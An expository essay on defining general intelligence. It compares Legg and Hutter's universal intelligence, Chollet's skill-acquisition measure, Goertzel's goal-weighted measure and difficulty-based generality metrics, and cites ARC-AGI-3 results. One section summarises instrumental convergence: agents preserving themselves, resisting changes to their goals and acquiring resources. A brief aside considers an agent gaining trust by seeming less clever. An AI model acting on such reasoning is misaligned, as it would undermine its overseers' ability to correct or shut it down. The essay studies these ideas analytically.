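# Does general intelligence split into goal achievement and generality, and what follows for safety?

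## Intelligence defined as achieving goals in many environments

Universal intelligence is a formal measure of how intelligent an agent is, where an agent can be a person, an animal, a machine or anything else that takes in information and acts. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the full version in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their one-sentence definition, which they also expressed mathematically, is that intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, where the measure is still used. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use it to give some formal grounding to the terms "human-level AI" and "superintelligence", though they say they do not mean it literally.

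The one-sentence definition combines success at goals with breadth, but a system could have a great deal of one and little of the other. The word "goals" also suggests an agent that wants something, and many of the worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue their own aims. If a system can be broadly competent without such aims, AI developers have options they would otherwise lack. It therefore matters what the definition requires, and the formula specifies this more precisely than the sentence.

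### From seventy definitions to one

Legg and Hutter began by collecting other people's definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems.

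Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it involves succeeding by some objective, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different objectives and environments. Together, these give the one-sentence definition. The definition does not include learning, planning or reasoning because Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent that lacked them would fail in many environments, and an agent with quite different capacities, including some that humans lack, could succeed.

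Some definitions in the collection do not fit Legg and Hutter's own. Terman's mentions no objective, and they set it aside because it only moves the problem to defining "abstract thinking". They also rejected definitions that treat efficiency as part of intelligence, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, which includes making optimal use of limited resources. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. They derived their own definition from ten psychologists' definitions, which they chose for taking a similar view. Their definition therefore sums up only one of several traditions, the one in which intelligence means success. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six kinds of definition and prefers one based on prediction, in which intelligence is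 the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

### The parts of the formula

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, is a rule that does the same for each possible next observation and reward.

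Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In each round the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, "one head" wins half the time and either of the other guesses only a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess one head in every round. If the coins may be biased, a better policy is to keep count of the results and change the guess if, given the count, another number of heads seems more likely.

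Next comes a measure of success in a single environment. The obvious candidate is total reward, but totals depend on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick starter leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per round, but with a factor of 0.95 an agent looks only about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter therefore admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. (The coin game would need shrinking prizes to qualify.) The value of a policy in an environment is then just its expected total reward:

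$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward in the first round, $r_2$ the reward in the second, and so on. $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Because of the limit on rewards, the value is never more than 1.

The "wide range of environments" becomes the set $E$ of all computable environments that meet this limit. An environment is computable if a program could work out its probabilities. $E$ is infinite, so its members can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string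 usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

Their reason for this choice is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations ought to do well on average, Legg and Hutter hold, and weighting by simplicity makes sure that it does. The full measure is:

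$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent's Legg-Hutter score is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with each reward multiplied by that environment's weight.

An environment's complexity differs from its difficulty. An environment could have a very intricate structure, and so a high $K$ and a tiny weight, yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent did, even if it did nothing.

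Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition that practical tests might approximate by sampling environments, and they rank simple agents by reasoning about how each would score. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses every regularity. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, also scores very low because it does nothing useful outside chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. An agent that also looks ahead scores higher still. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward on every turn. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times the reward that resting would give on that turn, so an agent that considers only the next reward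 never chooses to climb. Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score.

### A specialist and a generalist with nearly the same score

A small example shows how the sum behaves. The numbers are purely illustrative, and the example pretends that only three environments exist.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
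|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.244** |

The specialist performs perfectly in environment A and fails completely in the other two, while the generalist is middling in all three. The specialist's total score is higher by less than three per cent. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell that one of the systems fails at two of the three tasks.

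The near tie depends on which environment the specialist is good at. If it had been perfect only in environment C, it would have scored about 0.031. Deep Blue is closer to this case, because the rules of chess take many bits to write down. An agent that earns nothing outside one environment can never score more than that environment's weight, so narrow systems usually do badly in the full, infinite sum. But a narrow skill in a very simple environment still earns a lot of credit.

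The tie also depends on the reference machine. If a different machine swapped the complexities of A and B, making A slightly harder to describe and B slightly easier, the specialist would drop to 0.125 while the generalist stayed at 0.244. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change in this way, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), a shorter earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the effect could be significant for agents less complex than the reference machine.

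Some critics object to the weighted sum. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that a single weighted sum assumes that one can meaningfully compare and combine performance in different environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Even if either objection is right, the two columns of rewards, 1, 0, 0 and 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, still clearly differ, although their totals are equal. This leaves open whether intelligence is the total, or whether height and breadth are two separate things that the total mixes.

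### Where the goal sits

The formula has symbols for the agent and the environment but none for the goal. Legg and Hutter considered several ways to tell an agent what to achieve. Building in one goal would limit the agent to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would require a command of language that even dogs and cats lack. They use reward instead, much as animal trainers use treats. The agent's task is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. In this formalism, changing the reward rule creates a different environment. Genewein and colleagues also define an environment as its dynamics plus a reward function.

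Legg and Hutter knew that this was a simplification. Strictly speaking, the universe does not give rewards, and in humans the judgement that something hurts or pleases happens inside the person. They thought the most accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They would not give the agent control of the reward, because the perfect agent could then award itself the maximum forever. For convenience, they made the goal system part of the environment.

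As a result, the Legg-Hutter score measures how well a system's behavior satisfies a goal, whether or not the system has that goal. Any rule that turns histories into actions counts as an agent. Legg and Hutter's examples include an algorithm that prints the digits of $\sqrt{e}$, which has a score like any other agent, since some environments will happen to reward those digits. They also accept that a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough across environments. They describe intelligence as coming into effect when an agent has an objective "that it actively pursues", but the formula for $\Upsilon$ includes no test of whether an agent pursues anything.

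Readers easily miss this, as an exchange from June 2021 shows. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a long report on why advanced AI might threaten humanity, gave Legg's definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A reader with the username Linch noticed that the original refers to goals and environments, and asked whether the change was deliberate. Linch thought the two versions differed meaningfully, and gave the example of a child who completes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, without being particularly interested in it.

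Ngo replied that the rewording was meant to help people who did not know reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. Each environment includes a reward function that sets the goal, so "task" is an accurate word for an environment. The body is also part of the environment, because the agent only sends instructions to it. On this view, one policy that controls first a crane and then a toy arm is a single agent in two environments. Ngo had added "cognitive" because a naive reader of the original might conclude that a physically stronger agent is more intelligent.

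Linch had not known that the reward was part of the environment, and became less sure of the objection. Another worry was that if intelligence is defined as whatever succeeds across environments, nobody can ask whether being smarter might sometimes leave an agent worse off overall. Linch wanted to keep that question open, and mentioned situations in which an agent gains trust by proving that it is not very clever. Ngo agreed that defining intelligence by cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful for thinking about advanced AI than defining it by results, even if both definitions ranked every possible agent in the same order.

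### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

In two claims from the philosophy of AI, the goal is again part of the agent. Bostrom (2012) gave both claims their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. For example, a superintelligent machine could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which would be easy to build. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold very complex motivations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the thesis, which it describes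 as assuming that intelligence determines how effectively an agent achieves its goals, while values determine which goals it pursues.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek many of the same means. An agent can usually do more to bring about a future outcome if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. It has a similar reason to keep others from changing its final goals. Acquiring resources is another common example. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's wording of the thesis. The first is that certain means would improve the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means.

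## Three distinctions inside one definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet took "achieve goals" in Legg and Hutter's definition to refer to skill at particular tasks, and "in a wide range of environments" to refer to generality and adaptation. He also read the definition as implying that an agent whose tasks are not known in advance can succeed at many of them only if it can learn new ones.

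Chollet linked the two parts to two old views of the mind. In 1968, Minsky described AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. He saw the mind as a large collection of fairly fixed programs. Alan Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong about people, but he wants to measure how well machines learn because he considers skill alone poor evidence of intelligence.

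### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it any more general. One way is to build in knowledge. If an engineer writes a chatbot by specifying an answer to every expected question, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Deep Blue is a far more sophisticated example of this. The other way is to use training data. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move, and responds to a new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the table would play well, but it would fail in any situation unlike them.

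His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Skill is much better evidence of a general ability to learn in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the same ability would have let them learn many other things. A program may have reached the same level by a method that works only for chess.

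Chollet therefore equates intelligence with efficiency at acquiring skills. Lightly abbreviated, his formula is:

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\,\right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in some chosen scope. $\theta_T$ is the skill level that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets partial credit.

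In the fraction, $P$ is the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and $E$ is the relevant new information it receives in training. $GD$, the generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest perfect answer to the training examples would supply. All three are measured relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems, each with a $P$ of 0.1, reach the same skill on a task with a $GD$ of 0.5. If the first needs an $E$ of 0.4 and the second an $E$ of 0.9, the fraction is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If a developer had written the whole solution into a system beforehand, $GD$ would be zero and the task would add nothing to the system's intelligence.

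This is a real disagreement with Legg and Hutter, who accept that a gigantic look-up table could be highly intelligent. The AI researcher Pei Wang would also exclude the table. His definition, which Chen quotes, is that intelligence is the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chollet is also warier of Occam's razor than Legg and Hutter are. Suppose a program has to label points on a line, and its training examples are −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that stores every example and copies the nearest label gets it right. Chollet concludes that a program prepared for the unexpected has to be longer than the shortest one that fits its training examples.

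Chollet's own tests are meant to make high scores hard to get through task-specific preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), from the organisation he co-founded, describes the latest test, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player who needs ten times as many moves as a strong human gets only 1 per cent of the credit for a level. Even so, the foundation found that human ingenuity could substitute for the model's. It hired researchers to write scaffolds, ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and carries out its outputs, with three of the games in mind. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of a fourth game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on a fifth game the score stayed at 0.

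In March 2026 leading models scored below 1 per cent without such help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard scaffold that lets it keep notes, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests but does not tell it how to play. The model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Training on similar games may have helped, as ARC Prize believes it did on its two earlier tests, but ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the published ones. Chollet's 2019 comparison of deep learning systems to his table of stored situations no longer fits the best models.

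Efficiency at learning is still not quite the same as breadth. A look-up table could cover an enormous range of tasks without learning anything, while an animal might learn one kind of task very fast and no other.

### Goals and environments weighted separately

Chollet's tasks come with their scoring rules attached, as Legg and Hutter's environments do. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on artificial general intelligence for decades, pulls the two apart. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, treats a goal as a function that turns a history of interaction into rewards, and the agent receives the goal as an extra input. He calls his measure pragmatic general intelligence:

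$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\;\gamma(g,\mu)\;\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\;V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment. For example, checkmate can have a large weight at a chessboard and none in a kitchen. $V$ is the agent's expected reward for goal $g$ over a length of time $T$. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if $T$ is a sensible length of time for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. Evaluators can choose both sets of weights, so they don't have to favour simple environments.

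Two robots might be scored on fetching and cleaning in a kitchen and a warehouse, with equal weight on all four combinations. The first fetches perfectly in both places but cannot clean. The second does both jobs perfectly in the kitchen but can do neither in the warehouse. Both score 0.5, but the first is broad in environments and narrow in goals, while the second is narrow in environments and broad in goals.

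Discussions of power often blur these two kinds of breadth. A comment on the forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* distinguishes the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in one fixed environment, which comes from power and resources, from the ability to earn high reward in many environments. A billionaire can get many things done in today's economy, but an agent that might be placed in any computable environment can rely only on its reasoning.

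Goertzel's sum still gives a single total, like Legg and Hutter's, so he defines "intellectual breadth" separately, by how evenly an agent's success spreads over goals and environments. He describes this breadth as largely independent of the agent's capability. In his formula, the goals come from $\gamma$, regardless of what the agent itself pursues. Chollet likewise assumes that a system aims to produce skilled programs, and says he does not attempt to model why.

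### Performance, prediction and pursuit

"Goal achievement versus generality" can therefore mean more than one thing. The plainest meaning is performance versus breadth. Performance is how well a system does at one task, such as its expected reward in one environment. Breadth is the range of tasks it does well. Both describe results, regardless of how the system gets them.

The distinction between prediction and choice concerns how a system gets its results. A predictor assigns probabilities to observations or statements. To choose, a system must also compare the predicted results of different actions and pick one, which requires some ranking of results. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point out that a purely predictive model has no such ranking, because it captures patterns among symbols but does not order them as good or bad. A commenter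 on *disentangling competence and intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a system that only observes the world and forms highly accurate beliefs about it, with no ability or desire to change anything. The commenter would call this system very intelligent, but others would not. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) reports the view of Pezzulo, Parr and Friston that passive generative AI can't genuinely make sense of things, because it lacks a closed loop between action and perception.

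Finally, being able to reach a goal differs from pursuing it. A system is able to reach a goal if its behavior would score well on that goal under suitable conditions. It pursues the goal if it acts to bring the outcome about and adjusts when circumstances change. A goal that a system pursues in this way is its own, even if it came from elsewhere, just as people's hunger is their own even though it came from evolution.

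Six cases show how the distinctions cut across each other.

| Case | Performance and breadth | Prediction and choice | Ability and pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reliable at one very simple task | Neither; it compares a reading with a setting | Holds a temperature and corrects for an open window |
| Chess program | Superhuman at one game | Predicts positions and picks a move | Pursues a win, but only on the board |
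| Human savant | Extraordinary at one skill, poor at some everyday tasks | Both | Pursues many goals, most of them unrelated to the skill |
| Look-up table | As good and as broad as its entries | Neither while it runs | Can reach goals; pursuit is disputable |
| Language model that only answers questions | Good at a very wide range of questions | Mostly prediction | Can supply the means to many goals; little sign of pursuing any |
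| Autonomous software agent | Good at a wide range of computer tasks | Both | Pursues an assigned task over many steps |

Pursuing a goal evidently does not take much intelligence. A thermostat is more plausibly described as pursuing a goal than the question-answering model is, although the model is better at nearly everything else.

The savant might be someone who can name the weekday of any date but needs help with shopping. On a graph of test scores, the savant and the chess program could look alike, each with one high peak. But even a person with very uneven abilities can usually recognise faces and find the way around a room, which a chess program cannot do. The same LessWrong commenter similarly contrasts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which is brilliant in one domain, with animals, which handle a great variety of real situations without being brilliant at any. The commenter also suggests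 that generality depends on a system's architecture and competence on its size, so that GPT-3 is more intelligent than the smaller GPT-2 but no more general. That is true only if generality means the kinds of problem a system can attempt. If it means the range of tasks done well, size increases it too, because a larger model passes tests that a smaller one fails.

The look-up table is the hardest case. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* objects that definitions such as Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's do not specify what internal organisation makes success intelligent rather than accidental. Nobody could distinguish a complete table from an agent that plans by observing behavior alone. If behavior is enough for pursuit, the table pursues goals wherever its entries cover the changed circumstances, but it pursues none if a system must also represent an outcome and compare ways of reaching it.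 Anyone designing an exact test of goal-directedness has to choose between these two definitions.

The question-answering model and the software agent may contain the same network. A scaffold and an assignment turn the first into the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when changes to its scaffold let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with these changes. So a score measures a model together with its scaffold, and whether a system pursues a goal may also depend on both. The question-answering model is also not a pure predictor if its developers trained it on people's judgements of better and worse answers, because those judgements supply the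 ranking that prediction lacks.

### Can anyone define generality without goals?

One objection to splitting the definition is that breadth has to be breadth of something. In an early paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), Legg and Hutter themselves inferred the goal from the idea of success. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to drop "intelligence" from AI evaluation and keep only generality, which they define as a model's expected performance across a distribution of tasks:

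$$E_G(M) = \mathbf{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[\,f_M(t)\,]$$

$Q$ is the distribution of tasks, and $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Defining $f_M$ requires a scoring rule for each task, so defining generality does too.

The objection is correct about the concept, and in practice it means that a system is only ever general relative to some set of scored tasks. Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that any two optimization methods do equally well on average over every possible problem, if all problems count equally. He adds that people are more specialised than they feel. They can find close to the shortest route through a few points on a map. But when asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb, which is to go to the farthest point each time.

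But this doesn't make performance and breadth the same thing. The spread of a set of numbers can't be defined without those numbers, but it measures something different from their average. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their own formula can give two models equal averages even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They conclude that a meaningful evaluation must consider how performance is distributed over difficulty as well as the average.

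The objection is even weaker against the distinction between ability and pursuit, because a system need not share the goal that an examiner scores it on, just as the child in Linch's example did not. Similarly, when an examiner marks a weather forecast for accuracy, saying that the forecaster has the "goal" of accuracy adds nothing to the fact that someone is marking the forecast. The LessWrong commenter concedes the same about the pure observer, which is goal-directed only if one chooses to describe having accurate beliefs as a goal. Generality therefore requires goals in the sense of standards. Whether a system could become very general without coming to pursue goals is a separate question that no definition can settle.

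### Does an intelligent system have to form its own goals?

The other objection, from the opposite direction, is that Legg and Hutter's definition begins too late. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that defining a goal already defines a problem, while general intelligence starts earlier, with the formation of problems. In their view, an intelligence that works only on goals it already has can't be fully general. Giving the agent a "universal goal" covering everything wouldn't help, because any action that served one part of the goal would damage another. They think goals take shape gradually, sometimes while agents who don't know each other's aims are interacting. They call this process open-ended intelligence, and they want to explain what it means to become intelligent. Goertzel is sympathetic to this view. He regards intelligence as open-ended and impossible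 to capture in a single number, with skill at achieving goals as only one measurable aspect.

If Weinbaum and Veitas are right, evaluators who supply a system's goals leave out part of what they want to measure. Ma and Narayanan disagree. They list motivation among four properties that intelligence needs, along with prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, but they regard creating new goals autonomously as a human trait. They think an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. This reply is partly a matter of definition, since calling the trait human doesn't show that a system could be just as general without it.

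The argument about a universal goal is weaker than it looks. It would rule out an agent that had to pursue every goal at once, but Legg and Hutter, like Goertzel, score an agent on each goal separately. For example, a builder can be good at both putting up walls and knocking them down without wanting to do both to the same wall.

Weinbaum and Veitas are more convincing when they say that finding the problem is part of solving it. Real instructions leave many things unstated, and a system that needs every objective spelled out will fail at much of what people want done. *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting as one of four components of agentic intelligence and tests it by making the player work out what counts as winning. But the official prompt at launch included the sentence "Your goal is to win," so the foundation supplied the final goal and left the system to discover what winning meant in each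 game. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100 per cent. Given that prompt, these scores are good evidence that a system can form intermediate goals to serve a final goal that someone else gave it.

Games are not evidence about final goals, because the designer of each game fixes its win condition. Someone deciding what is worth doing with a career has no predetermined answer to find. A system that could not originate final goals would need people to supply them. That would limit its independence, but Weinbaum and Veitas do not show that it would limit the range of tasks the system could do when asked.

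## Measuring performance and breadth separately

Measuring a system's breadth takes more than checking how much its scores vary from task to task, because tasks differ in difficulty and even a very general system fails at the hardest ones. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, give the example of a pocket calculator, which counts as general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not count as general, because it would fail at problems as easy as 3 × 5.

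They therefore defined generality as being consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones, and applied this definition to programs that play Atari and other video games. They estimated each game's difficulty from the programs' results, so a program's generality score could change when they added other programs to the comparison. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and a larger group published a version that avoids this problem when testers can work out a task's difficulty from the task itself.

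### Success plotted against difficulty

Testers first place each task on a scale of difficulty, $h$. In a memory test, for example, $h$ could be the number of items to remember. At each level they record the share of tasks that the agent solves, $\psi(h)$. The agent's capability is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh$$

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a capability of 5, as does any other agent with the same area under its curve of success rate against difficulty.

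Generality depends on the shape. To measure it, testers calculate the curve's first moment, which gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

$$M = \int h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing $M$ by $\Psi$ gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If the agent solves all the easiest tasks and then stops, this average is exactly half its capability. An agent that misses easy tasks but makes up for them with harder ones has a higher average. The spread, $S$, measures the excess, and generality, $\Gamma$, is one divided by the spread:

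$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

Here are three agents with the same capability, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Agent | $\Psi$ | Average difficulty of successes | $M$ | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves nothing up to 5 and everything above | 5 | 7.5 | 37.5 | about 7.07 | about 0.14 |

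For the second agent, for instance, $2M - \Psi^2$ is 50 − 25, and the square root of 25 is 5.

Because generality can be infinite, the researchers also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. The three agents score 1, 0 and −1. An agent scores about 0 if its success is unrelated to difficulty, and a negative score means it tends to do worse on easier tasks.

Highly general agents are also easier to predict. If an agent with zero spread solves a task, it solves every easier task too. Of two such agents, the more capable one solves every task the other solves. The researchers hoped the measures would eventually help people build AI that is general but limited in capability.

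The exact formula matters here. Dhar and colleagues, who adopt the idea, give a different formula for spread, which measures how widely an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty:

$$S^2 = \int (h - \bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Here $\bar h$ is that average. With this formula, the agent that solves only the easy half and the agent that solves only the hard half both have a spread of about 3.23, so they count as equally general. An agent that solved every task would have a spread of about 9.13 and count as less general than either. The 2021 formula correctly gives that agent a spread of 0.

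### Results for people, animals and programs

The 2021 researchers wanted to know whether capability and generality vary separately in practice. They also wanted to test the psychologist Charles Spearman's old hypothesis that abilities are less closely correlated in more able people. In terms of the new measures, the hypothesis predicts that generality falls as capability rises.

In one experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. Each maze was a lattice with yellow dots, and the task was to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The average normalised generality was 0.31, but about 13 per cent scored below 0. Some of these people may have used a strategy that suits certain mazes, such as always going for the nearest dots, and so failed at easy mazes where it doesn't work.

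Another experiment asked 48 people and 12 programs to supply the missing or next letter in 35 letter series. The researchers measured difficulty by a variant of Kolmogorov complexity rather than by how well people did. Among the people, capability and generality had a correlation of 0.36, so the more capable tended to be somewhat more general, the opposite of what Spearman's hypothesis predicts. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series based on such progressions, but not simple series that followed other patterns.

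The highest correlation, 0.92, came from object recognition. People, macaques and six types of neural network saw a distorted picture of an object and then chose which of two objects it showed. The researchers warn against reading much into this correlation. The pictures covered only a small range of difficulty, and the data combined the results of 1,472 people into one curve and those of five macaques into another. With this design, higher capability almost automatically produces a steeper curve, which alone might explain the correlation. There were also only eight curves to compare.

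The measures have also been applied to rats. Ten rats had to tell a new odour from up to 71 they had already smelled. Most rats' success rates changed little as the number of odours grew, so their generality was low. This casts doubt on the idea that the test measures a fixed memory capacity. The usual score relies on that idea, because it assumes that a rat remembers everything up to some limit and then fails.

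The maze results are the clearest evidence that performance and breadth can vary independently. But they cover only one kind of task, and a person who is very general at mazes may be very bad at languages.

### What the difficulty scale decides

In another of the 2021 experiments, 419 programs sorted 150 iris flowers into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. One measure of a flower's difficulty was how many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. The other was how many questions a decision tree needed to classify it. A neural network had the highest capability by the first measure, and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, had the highest by the second. The most general program also differed between the two measures. By the first measure, more capable programs tended to be less general, which was the only notable support for Spearman's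 hypothesis in the study.

Measured capability depends on the numbers assigned to the difficulty levels, even if everyone agrees on their order. Suppose a tester replaces each difficulty $h$ in the table above with $h^2/10$. The scale still runs from 0 to 10 and the tasks stay in the same order, but the boundary between the easy and hard halves moves from 5 to 2.5. The three agents, which all had a capability of 5, now have capabilities of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The first agent is still perfectly general, because perfect generality depends only on the order of the tasks.

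There is no agreed way to choose these numbers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale that measures improvement in equal units, the way Celsius measures temperature. A claim that one system has twice the capability of another is therefore hard to interpret unless the difficulty scale has a clear meaning, such as the number of odours to remember.

Covering the easy tasks is also different from covering many subjects. Suppose a test is half arithmetic and half French at every level of difficulty. An agent that can do all the arithmetic and none of the French has a flat curve at 0.5. An agent that gets half the questions right in each subject at every level has the same curve, so both have a spread of 5, although the first is a reliable specialist and the second an unreliable generalist. The measure reflects the fact that the specialist misses easy questions, but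 not that they are all in French.

One way around this is to draw a separate curve for each ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a later project that Hernández-Orallo also worked on. The scales cover different kinds of reasoning and knowledge, along with features such as how unusual a question is. For example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The model followed written rules, and its ratings agreed well with people's.

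Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and drew 18 curves for each. In one of their examples, a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low, even though its levels add up to 9 and the required levels add up to only 5. In the test results, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while several kinds of reasoning improved in models that work through a problem step by step before answering, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

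### Do AI benchmarks measure one ability?

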